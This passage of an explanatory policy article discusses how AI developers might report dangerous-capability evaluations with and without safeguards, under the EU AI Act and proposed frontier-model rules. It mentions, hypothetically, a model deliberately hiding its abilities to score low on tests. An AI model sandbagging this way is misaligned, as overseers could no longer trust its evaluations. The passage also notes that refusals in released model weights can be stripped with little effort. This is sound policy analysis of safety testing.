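The EU's AI Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice. Under the code's second draft, developers would be asked to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, and to evaluate capability and propensity separately. That is close to what Bowen and colleagues want, but they warned that later drafts might drop it. A draft also can't establish what developers have to report now.

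Article 92 of the Act lets authorities evaluate general-purpose models through ordinary programming access or other technical means, including access to the source code where necessary. Bowen and colleagues want safety agencies to also have access to versions without safeguards. A power to inspect a model does not require the company to publish results, but it would let an authority check figures that the company keeps confidential.

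At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would go further. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its release. Independent evaluators would also have access similar to employees', which could let them see results from versions without safeguards.

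### The case against full disclosure

Publishing detailed results could help attackers by showing them which dangerous tasks a model does best, and so where to focus. Bowen and colleagues accept this and suggest that companies publish only whether a model crosses a given threshold. Government institutes would receive the details in confidence and write public summaries.

But a threshold can hide large changes that don't cross it. With a limit of 60%, a rise from 20% to 55% wouldn't show. Companies could instead publish relative changes, for example that success has doubled and compliance has halved since the last model. In the running example, that would reveal the offsetting without disclosing the success rate or the tasks.

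Making a helpful-only model also creates a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access to the model and secure it well. Their Llama results also suggest that a thief who took the released weights of those models could have removed most of the refusals with little effort. For models like these, the extra danger comes less from a new ability than from having another copy to guard and more people who can use it. This argument is weaker for a company that relies on filters outside the model and has never built a helpful-only version that works well.

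Outside testing raises the same concern, because each additional evaluator with access could be the source of a leak. Bowen and colleagues propose strict security rules and confidentiality agreements. Anthropic says it already gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This practice doesn't settle how many evaluators should have access or who should choose them.

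Bowen and colleagues also concede that their proposal is mainly about misuse by people. If a model deliberately hid its abilities, it could score low even without safeguards, and the two-by-two table would underestimate the danger. Companies would need separate tests for hidden abilities.

Automated tests are fairly cheap to repeat in all four cells of the table, but expert trials are not. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Testing two models this way, each with and without safeguards, would take four such exercises, with new participants each time so that nobody benefits from practice.

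A cheaper design would run the expert trial only without safeguards and save every request. Evaluators could then send the saved requests to the protected version and count how many it answers. This method would probably overstate the safeguards' strength, because real users rephrase a request after a refusal. Repeating the full trial with a few participants would help estimate that error.
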